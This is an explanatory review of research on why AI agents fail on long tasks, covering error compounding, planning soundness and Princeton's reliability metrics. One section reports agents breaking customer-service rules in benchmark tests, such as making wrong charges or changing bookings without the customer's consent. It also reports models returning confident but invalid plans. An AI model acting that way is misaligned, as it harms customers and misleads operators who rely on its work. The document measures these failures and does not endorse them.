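Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated the total it had reported on the previous turn. If a model wrongly reports 40 and then correctly adds 7 to get 47, the second turn counts as correct. An early mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong, but accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

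The growing context alone might have caused this, or the model might have been self-conditioning, with earlier errors prompting new ones. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With no mistakes in the history, any drop since turn 1 must come from the length of the context, so any further drop as they added mistakes must be due to those mistakes.

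They found both effects. Larger models handled length better, and the biggest, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes. But their accuracy fell as the share of planted mistakes rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text. After a run of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

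Self-conditioning can't explain Qwen3-32B's short horizon, since the horizon ends at the first mistake. It matters for tasks that allow recovery, because it makes an agent less accurate when it needs to fix a mistake.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or they may have avoided self-conditioning because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they thought about each turn afresh. Gemma 3 models that Sinha and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned, but they also kept their earlier reasoning in context, so the comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right.

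Reasoning gives less protection against errors in earlier attempts at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each solution, and asked for a new one. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, seeing one wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41%. GPT-5 lost less than one percentage point on those problems and about six points on a similar set from 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro lost between zero and four points. Even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong, most of the open models still did worse than they did without it.

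These results are compatible with Sinha's. A wrong total on turn 40 doesn't affect how to look up a word on turn 41, whereas a wrong proof suggests an approach to the same problem. A coding agent that has tried three failed fixes for one bug is closer to the proof case. The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that stronger models are less affected, although the problem sets were small.

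Another experiment confirms that length and earlier errors each lower accuracy separately. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that changing the correctness of the first part of a long answer changed the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy also fell with length when the share of earlier errors stayed the same.

### Uneven steps and unclear plans

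Sinha and colleagues accept the objection that real tasks rarely consist of equally easy steps and do not come with a plan. They describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where the number of steps and the accuracy of each depend on the chosen plan, and several plans may be correct. They reply that only a controlled task can separate execution errors from bad planning or missing knowledge.

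They also read annotated records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based world of household chores). These figures suggest that the problem occurs outside controlled experiments. They don't establish how often earlier errors caused the failure, because the categories counted included overlong plans and misjudged progress, and no one had manipulated the agents' histories.

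If steps are independent but an agent is less accurate on some than on others, the optimistic arithmetic always overstates its chance of success. Suppose an agent is perfect on 198 steps of a 200-step task and has an even chance on each of the other two. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, for which the formula predicts success 37% of the time, but the true figure is 25%. The 198 easy steps can't be improved, but perfecting either hard step would double the success rate.

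Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this pattern in recent reasoning models. *LEAD* tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models were given the winning strategy and asked for each move in a fresh context. At n = 15, which takes 255 moves, GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so the hard moves were not simply too difficult for language models in general. Asking for eight moves at a time helped on the hardest moves, and when GPT-5.2 got the first of the eight right, it usually continued correctly. Evidently, correct work in the context can help a model, just as errors there can hurt it.

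A more basic objection is that accuracy on single steps may not determine the horizon at all. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next. Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, solved 82.8% of single problems. The formula predicts 68.5% on chains of two, but the model solved only 35.1%. Part of the shortfall may come from awkward numbers that make the later problems harder.

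That can't explain the results after training. The table compares the original model with two that Motwani and colleagues trained, one only on single problems and the other on progressively longer chains.

| Training | Single problems | Chains of two | Chains of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 82.8% | 35.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 3.9% |
| Chains of up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 9.8% |

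The two trained models are almost equally good at single problems, but one is much better at chains of problems. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long tasks require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, that practice on short problems doesn't teach. This is evidence against the simplest optimistic view, that better steps are enough, but it also gives a different reason for optimism, because training improved the missing skills.

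*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) supports both points. A model trained on four-step tasks chose every action correctly at that length. On longer tasks, its accuracy on actions after the fourth stage fell to 68.8% with eight steps and 50.4% with 16, even when it was given a correct history. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 16-step tasks reached 99.4% accuracy at that length.

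Some failures on long tasks come only from the limits that testers impose. *Odysseys* (2026) is a benchmark of long, realistic web tasks in which the model has to do its own planning. Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer than 45% of the tasks perfectly when it had to stop after 100 steps, but 76.5% when it was allowed 200, so it evidently made useful progress in the second hundred steps.

### How long contexts affect execution

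A longer context doesn't hurt performance equally on every part of a task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time with reasoning off. At each step the model had to write a running count, add two numbers, and flag any record it had already seen. The model never lost count in 8,000 steps, but its rate of first errors in spotting repeats rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the repeated records had first appeared much further back.

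A block of irrelevant text before each record made the model lose count in all 20 runs but affected its addition much less. Serval then removed the irrelevant text and put a false count in the model's history, and the model kept counting from the false number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps. Serval tested a small model without reasoning, but the results show that a value can be lost or corrupted while the rest of the work looks normal.

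A larger reasoning model can carry more complicated values over many steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a fixed-length fingerprint. The model had to make 196 tool calls and carry four large numbers from each call to the next. One wrong digit would ruin the result. On one provider's servers, the model was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. But another 71 runs produced no answer, some because Pai and Xian aborted them during development. If all of these count as failures, the success rate is 20%.

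Runs usually failed unless the model's earlier reasoning stayed in its context. Moving the same text into an ordinary message did not help. But Sinha's Qwen3 models worked well without their earlier reasoning, because their previous answer contained the total, which was all they needed to continue.

The same point helps explain why experiments on shortening the context disagree. Sinha and colleagues found that non-reasoning models lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns. Mittal (2026) found the opposite in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a study of nine non-reasoning models, mostly from 2024. Each doubling in the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by half with a shortened one. Some of Mittal's tasks involved several account balances or a long sequence of edits, so older turns were more likely to matter.

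A long search history can make models worse at web research. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models. As failed searches piled up, the models often gave up or offered an explicitly uncertain answer long before their context was full, even on some questions they usually solved. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, 58% of GLM-4.7's attempts ended this way. Telling it to keep searching made almost no difference.

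Clearing the history helped. GLM-4.7's accuracy rose from 34% to 49% when it periodically replaced its history with a summary, and Qwen3.5's rose from 35% to 54% when it delegated searches to sub-agents that reported only their conclusions. Much of the improvement came from searching for longer, since both models used more than twice as many tool calls.

Summaries hurt performance when agents had to remember what they had already done. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email and payments. Tighter context limits lowered the success rate, particularly on longer tasks. They also widened the gap between the number of tasks solved in at least one of two runs and the number solved in both, so the agent became inconsistent on some tasks it had solved reliably.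 After a summary, the agent attempted more actions that the apps rejected and repeated more of its earlier work, even though it could look up lost facts again.

Better summaries may remove much of this disadvantage. Min and colleagues compared how an agent behaved just before and just after each summary, and used the results to rewrite the summarising instructions. The new instructions also worked for another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which solved more tasks in each of two runs than it had with its full history. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) takes a related approach. Since a model often reasons better in a short context than in a long one, it can learn to imitate its own short-context behaviour on long tasks, without a stronger model to teach it.

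## The view that reasoning models do not plan soundly

Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and tested how well they carried it out. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that models go wrong earlier, when they write the plan. In his view, language models write plans that look right, but nothing about how they work ensures that the plans can be carried out.

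### Planning as a formal task

In computer science, a planning problem consists of a set of possible states, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which change the state. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing sits on the block. It can then put that block on the table or on another block that has nothing on top.

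Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions solve it: lift C, put it on the table, lift B, put it on C, lift A, put it on B. Someone who works through the goal in the order it is written might instead try this: lift C, put it on the table, lift A, put it on B, lift B, put it on C. The fifth action, lifting B, is illegal because A is on top of it, even though the plan looks as sensible as the first.

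A validator catches the mistake by simulating the plan. It checks the first action's preconditions against the starting state, applies the action's effects, checks the second action against the new state, and so on to the end. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan executable if every action passes, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. Researchers usually write planning problems in a formal language called PDDL and check the plans with a program called VAL, which reports the first action that fails and its unmet precondition.

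A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A classical planner is sound because it searches through states and applies only actions whose preconditions hold. A language model writes the plan as text, and nothing in that process rules out an illegal action.

### Plausible plans and the renaming test

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that planning requires both knowing what actions exist and how people usually go about such tasks, and being able to assemble that knowledge into a sequence whose parts don't interfere with each other. They accept that language models have much of this knowledge. It is enough to write an outline for a wedding that nobody will follow line by line, and they think many claims about planning ability rest on cases like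 this.

Proponents of this view say that models do approximate retrieval, which means producing something close to plans in the training data. Part of their argument is theoretical. A language model spends the same amount of computation on each token however hard the question is, so they conclude that it can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own.

In tests by Kambhampati and colleagues, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on average. Models did better when the researchers relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with one another, which fits the claim that models are weak at assembling actions into a plan. They did much worse when the researchers renamed the actions and objects. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, because the structure of the problem stays the same. The researchers took the drop as a sign that models were retrieving plans rather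 than working them out from the rules.

That inference is weaker than it looks. A drop shows that a model uses the meanings of the names, but someone who is reasoning might use them too, since a name like "unstack" is a reminder of what the action does. In their own tests, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues randomised the names of objects but kept the names of actions, because they thought that obscuring the action names would test symbol manipulation instead of planning.

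### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

Kambhampati's group built PlanBench in 2022 to measure these abilities. Its main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and a second version, Mystery Blocksworld, uses the same problems with obscured names. By September 2024 the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the first set, and no model reached 5% on the second. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the obscured names back raised its score only to 10%.

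OpenAI then released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it within a week.

| Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 97.8% |
| The same, obscured names | 52.8% |
| The same, random strings as names | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks, ordinary names | 23.6% |

The last row is hard to explain by compounding errors alone. The small problems need 2 to 16 actions and the large ones 20 to 40. Even if every small problem needed two actions and every large one needed 40, a constant error rate per action would predict 64% accuracy on the large problems. Each action must have become harder to choose as the number of blocks grew. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected from o1-preview's token counts that its reasoning length was capped, which may explain part of the drop.

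Given 100 problems with impossible goals, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. When problems used random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 small problems under every naming scheme in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview's average time ranged from 40 to 111 seconds per problem, and it cost about $42 per 100 problems.

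These results led Valmeekam and colleagues to write that o1 seemed to be an approximate reasoner, whereas earlier models were approximate retrievers. Their main objection was still that o1 gave no assurance that a plan was correct. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) proposed using reasoning models as better but still fallible sources of candidate plans, with a separate verifier to guarantee correctness.

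### Apple's puzzle experiments

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models break down altogether once a puzzle gets large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- Tower of Hanoi: move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves.
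- Checker Jumping: swap two rows of pieces, as in Pushkin and Abbé's later tests.
- River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks.

The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, without tools, and checked every move with a simulator. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 with versions that did not reason in writing, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds solved almost nothing, and extra attempts did not help. Past that size, the models lack capability and not just reliability, at least when they work without tools.

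Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models reasoned for longer as puzzles got harder, but reasoned less as they neared the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included a step-by-step algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. A later test on Checker Jumping gave the same result.

### Which of the findings survive

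The River Crossing results were partly a mistake. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so models had scored zero on unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version but kept the smaller ones, stressing that most failures began at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

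*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on only the solvable versions of River Crossing. With a four-person boat, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. River Crossing therefore does not support the idea that performance collapses as puzzles get larger, but it does show that a short plan can be harder to find than a long one.

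The Tower of Hanoi collapse has held up better. Lawsen argued that models were reaching the limit on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can hold the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks but not the 8,191 needed for 13, and Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most models had collapsed before nine disks, which take about 5,000 tokens to solve in full. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models were choosing to stop early, citing one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

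Early stopping would explain incomplete answers but not illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that in failed eight-disk solutions, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. To avoid long answers, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of it working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

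Reasoning effort also declined in the re-run, where the model used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too large for it. The cause is still unclear. The model may stop early on problems it can't solve, or its training may have discouraged very long answers.

The finding that supplying the algorithm does not help models has also held up, but it suggests that poor planning is not the cause of their failures. If models failed because they couldn't find the solution, giving it to them should have helped. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, examined this more closely with DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. They used a ten-disk puzzle, scrambled the disk labels so that a memorised answer would not work, and supplied a simple rule for each move. They asked for only the first c moves, and accuracy collapsed as c grew, although the puzzle and the rule stayed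 the same.

Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of its context. At each step of such a task only a few tokens matter, but the model gives a little weight to the others as well. In their account these small errors add up in proportion to the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two fitted numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of plausible wrong answers competing with the right one. When q = 2 it reduces to

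accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. If errors were independent, a model with 98% accuracy at 50 moves would still have 86% at 400. A steady build-up of noise can therefore cause a steep collapse without any point at which reasoning stops working. The noise arises inside the network and not from random word choice, which would explain why R1 still collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues turned that randomness off.

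Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task, using about 200,000 prompts, and it matched the results for most of them. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked again once they made the model follow a fixed method. A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause. But their theory also suggested a remedy: labeling each digit with its position so that the model could find it more easily. With those labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them.

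Models can also write a program instead of listing the moves. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. The program appears in many textbooks, so the result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could have devised it. MAKER, a system that has models vote on each move separately, later solved the puzzle with 20 disks.

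### Frontier models against classical planners

Problems where the solver must choose among many possible actions test planning better than Tower of Hanoi, which repeats one simple rule many times. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, generated 360 new problems of this kind in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include running an elevator, coordinating planetary rovers and pushing boxes in the game Sokoban. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's main test.

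Each model received the formal description of a problem and two worked examples from other domains, and had one attempt and no tools. VAL checked the answer. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA, a strong classical planner, 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core. They then repeated everything with random strings in place of the names. The last column is the score with random strings divided by the score with the original names, as in the robustness measure of Rabanser and colleagues.

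| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 0.74 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 0.94 |

The Gemini 3.1 Pro figures come from a 2026 revision, which Corrêa and colleagues retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. In that version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with ordinary names and 231 with random ones, while the best classical planner solved 234. Stronger models have come out since.

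These results are hard to reconcile with approximate retrieval. The problems were new, and a model that solves 231 of them with meaningless names must be working from the rules. Some of the valid plans in the 2025 tests had more than 500 actions, and one illegal action would have made any of them invalid. Names still affect some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random.

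The totals don't show how much results varied between domains. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, while LAMA solved 15. On the planetary rover problems, GPT-5 solved 14 and LAMA solved 34. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 Blocksworld problems with random names and 21 with ordinary ones, but its score on the elevator problems fell from 23 to 9 with random names. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so some of these differences may be due to luck, and the results don't show whether a model would solve the same problem again.

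GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of problems, but LAMA returned no plan when it failed. GPT-5 answered every problem within half an hour, and 155 of its answers contained no valid plan. Without a validator, a user could trust every plan from LAMA but would not know which of GPT-5's plans to trust.

Other recent tests are less favourable to models. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tests the parts of planning separately, for example by asking which actions are possible in a given state. All but a few of the models tested scored below 65%, and some of those low scorers were reasoning models. These scores may still be consistent with the competition results, because a planner needs only one good action at each step, while a complete list of possible actions has to include every one.

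Robotics adds physical constraints, such as whether an arm can reach an object without hitting something. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) tests 16 ways of using a language model in planners that handle these constraints, with 50 repetitions on each of seven sets of problems. It found that the models solved many new problems but did worse than the standard methods they replaced, and that limits on time or tokens widened the gap.

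Agents that act step by step can also fail to use a plan they could have made. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that an agent in their environment can always do at least as well as a model that writes its whole plan in advance, because the agent can write the same plan and then carry it out. Yet GPT-4o solved 77.5% of solvable tasks when it planned in advance and only 40% when it acted step by step. Across the four models tested, agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and most failed attempts ended with an illegal action. The researchers deliberately chose older models that do not reason at length, so the figures can't be applied to current reasoning models, though the comparison would be worth repeating on them.

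### "Cannot plan" and "gives no guarantee"

Kambhampati and colleagues made two claims that should be judged separately. The claim that language models can't plan by themselves was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is wrong for current reasoning models. The competition results are evidence against it, and so are the hard theorems that models now prove. A formal proof is much like a plan, because each step has to follow from the rules and the last step has to reach the goal. Some of these theorems had never been proved before, so the models could have retrieved techniques from their training data but not the proofs themselves.

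The theoretical argument no longer applies either. Each token still takes a fixed amount of computation, but a reasoning model can write more tokens on a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues noted in 2024 that step-by-step reasoning changes the problem the model is asked to solve.

The claim that models give no guarantee still holds, and success in mathematics does not count against it. A proof checker rejects every wrong attempt, so a researcher who wants a theorem needs only one success in any number of attempts, which is pass@k with a perfect checker. An agent that deploys software or moves money may get only one attempt, with nothing to stop an illegal step.

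The lack of a soundness guarantee doesn't determine how often a model fails. A method without one could produce a bad plan one time in three or one time in a million. Predicting the rate requires an account of where the errors come from, such as Raju and Netrapalli's, in which noise accumulates.

A classical planner's guarantee also covers only the problem as described. If the description of a warehouse leaves out a locked door, a sound planner may still route a robot through it. Most programming and office work has no complete description of its states and actions, so a classical planner can't be used for most of what people ask agents to do.

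When a task can be described formally, a model can help a planner instead of replacing it, and the errors to worry about depend on the model's job. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp have also had models write Python heuristics, which are rules of thumb that tell a classical planner where to search first. A bad heuristic wastes time, but the planner still rejects illegal actions. In one part of *SokoBench* (2026), a set of Sokoban puzzles, the model writes the description of the puzzle and a classical planner solves it. If the model puts one wall in the wrong square, the planner will return a valid plan for a different puzzle.

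## The view that training and testing reward peak performance over consistency

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, attribute the lag in reliability to what developers measure and train for. Developers aim for a higher average success rate, so their models succeed more often but aren't necessarily dependable. Kapoor and Narayanan see reliability as a separate property that needs its own tests and training. In *New Paper*, an essay about their study of AI agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe accuracy as how often agents fail and reliability as the nature of those failures. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. But for high-stakes autonomous work, they think unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are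 on track to reach that level.

If this view is right, reliability should have risen more slowly than accuracy, and the parts of reliability that developers don't train for should have risen most slowly.

### The Princeton tests

The final version of the study, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Rabanser and colleagues tested them on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and running code, and on 26 of the original 50 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

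The protocol calls for five attempts at each task under identical conditions. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- They had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, imitating how people type. A question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- They made tools fail at random, with time-outs, server errors and truncated data.
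- They renamed fields and changed the format of dates and numbers.

After each task, the agent was shown the record of its own work and asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records for rule violations, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent.

In the fault test, the software triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each of those calls up to three times before returning a fault to the agent, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so the agent saw a fault on only about 2% of calls. This may be why most models scored close to 1 on fault robustness.

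### Uneven progress

The *Provider* page for Google on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which hosts the study's results, lets readers compare two models of the same tier released 13 months apart. These are their scores on GAIA.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% |
| Consistent outcomes | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Consistent order of actions | 0.64 | 0.61 |
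| Consistent use of resources | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The newer model's stated confidence is closer to its actual success rate, but it is a worse guide to which answers are wrong. A discrimination score of 0.57 means that, for a randomly chosen success and failure, the agent rated the success higher 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Rabanser and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA has not, and in some of the latest models it has got worse. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scoring 0.72.

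Discrimination can fall without models becoming worse at judging their work. As a model solves more tasks, the remaining failures may be the ones that look most like successes. Either way, operators have a harder time deciding which results to check.

Some of the apparent overconfidence in earlier results came from errors in the benchmark's answer key, which made agents look overconfident when they were confident in a correct solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration was 0.56 on the original 50 airline tasks and 0.77 on the 26 checked ones.

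Consistency has improved least. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order, and the time and money they spent on a task varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than models that don't reason at length, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

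On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, models' scores for robustness to rewording range from 0.66 to 1.00. The worst agent lost a third of its accuracy when the instructions contained typos and abbreviations.

Safety, in the narrow sense of limited harm, has improved most clearly. By GPT-4o's assessment, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these figures depend on a fallible language model.

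They also point out that developers may have deliberately trained for calibration and safety, which improved, but may not yet be training for consistency and discrimination. This pattern fits their theory, but companies keep their training methods secret, so we can't tell from it whether developers neglected consistency or tried to improve it and found it hard.

### What the consistency score counts

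In the preprint of February 2026, a task earned credit for consistent outcomes only if all its attempts agreed. This was the result of a mistake. The formula subtracted from 1 the variance of the results divided by p(1 − p), but it used the sample variance, which for K passes and failures is p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). Whenever the attempts disagree, p cancels out:

score = 1 − K/(K − 1) = −1/(K − 1)

For five attempts, this is −0.25 for any number of successes from one to four, and the software turned negative scores into 0. The average over all tasks was therefore the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same result.

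Older figures from the project's website support this. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gave a score of 0.538 (14/26), and Princeton HAL's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gave 0.423 (11/26).

Four readers reported the problem, and the final version of the paper uses a different formula, (2p − 1)². With five attempts per task, the two formulas give these scores:

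| Successes out of five | Preprint | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The correction distinguishes degrees of partial consistency only if there are enough attempts. With three attempts, a mixed result is either one success or two, and both score 1/9. The score then still measures only the share of tasks where all attempts had the same outcome, on a slightly different scale.

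The current τ-bench results appear to come from three attempts at each task, although the paper specifies five. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three at each of 26 tasks) but no whole number of successes in 130 (five at each). The consistency score of 0.829 also fits three attempts exactly, with the same outcome every time on 21 tasks and different outcomes on five, and it doesn't fit five attempts. The same holds for the figures in Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

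On that reading, accuracy and consistency together nearly determine how many of the 26 tasks each agent always solved. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, which contributed between five and ten of its 62 successes. The rest came from tasks it solved all three times, so their number must be a multiple of three, which means it always solved either 18 or 19 tasks.

| Agent | Solved every time | Mixed results | Failed every time | Consistency score |
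|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.83 |

The consistency score rose by only 0.07 from the first agent to the last, while pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts, rose from at most 12% to about 70%. Claude 3 Haiku gets a high consistency score because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. A customer who wants a refund would find the last agent much more reliable than the first.

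Steady failure also partly explains the finding that small models are as consistent as large ones. The least accurate agent on GAIA solves 12.9% of the tasks, but its consistency score of 0.84 equals the best. For an agent with average accuracy a, the consistency score, which is the average of (2p − 1)², can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.55 for this agent and 0 for one with 50% accuracy, so consistency scores are comparable only between agents with similar accuracy.

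Some inconsistency remains however it is measured. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of GAIA tasks and had a consistency score of 0.60, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent* page. Those figures imply that after solving a task once, it solves it again on another attempt only about 76 to 80% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, released a month later, the same calculation gives 92 to 94%.

### What is left of the headline trend

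Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that its main result held after the correction. It finds that the newest models are clearly more accurate, but that their reliability did not improve at nearly the same rate. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, while on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors.

The correction could not have changed the overall trend much. Consistency of outcomes is a third of the consistency score, which is a third of overall reliability, so even a change of 0.2 in consistency of outcomes moves the overall score by only about 0.02. The final version also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers, which had been available in an input file and on websites that agents could visit. Agents that were better at searching may have gained more from these leaks, which would have exaggerated the rise in accuracy in the preprint.

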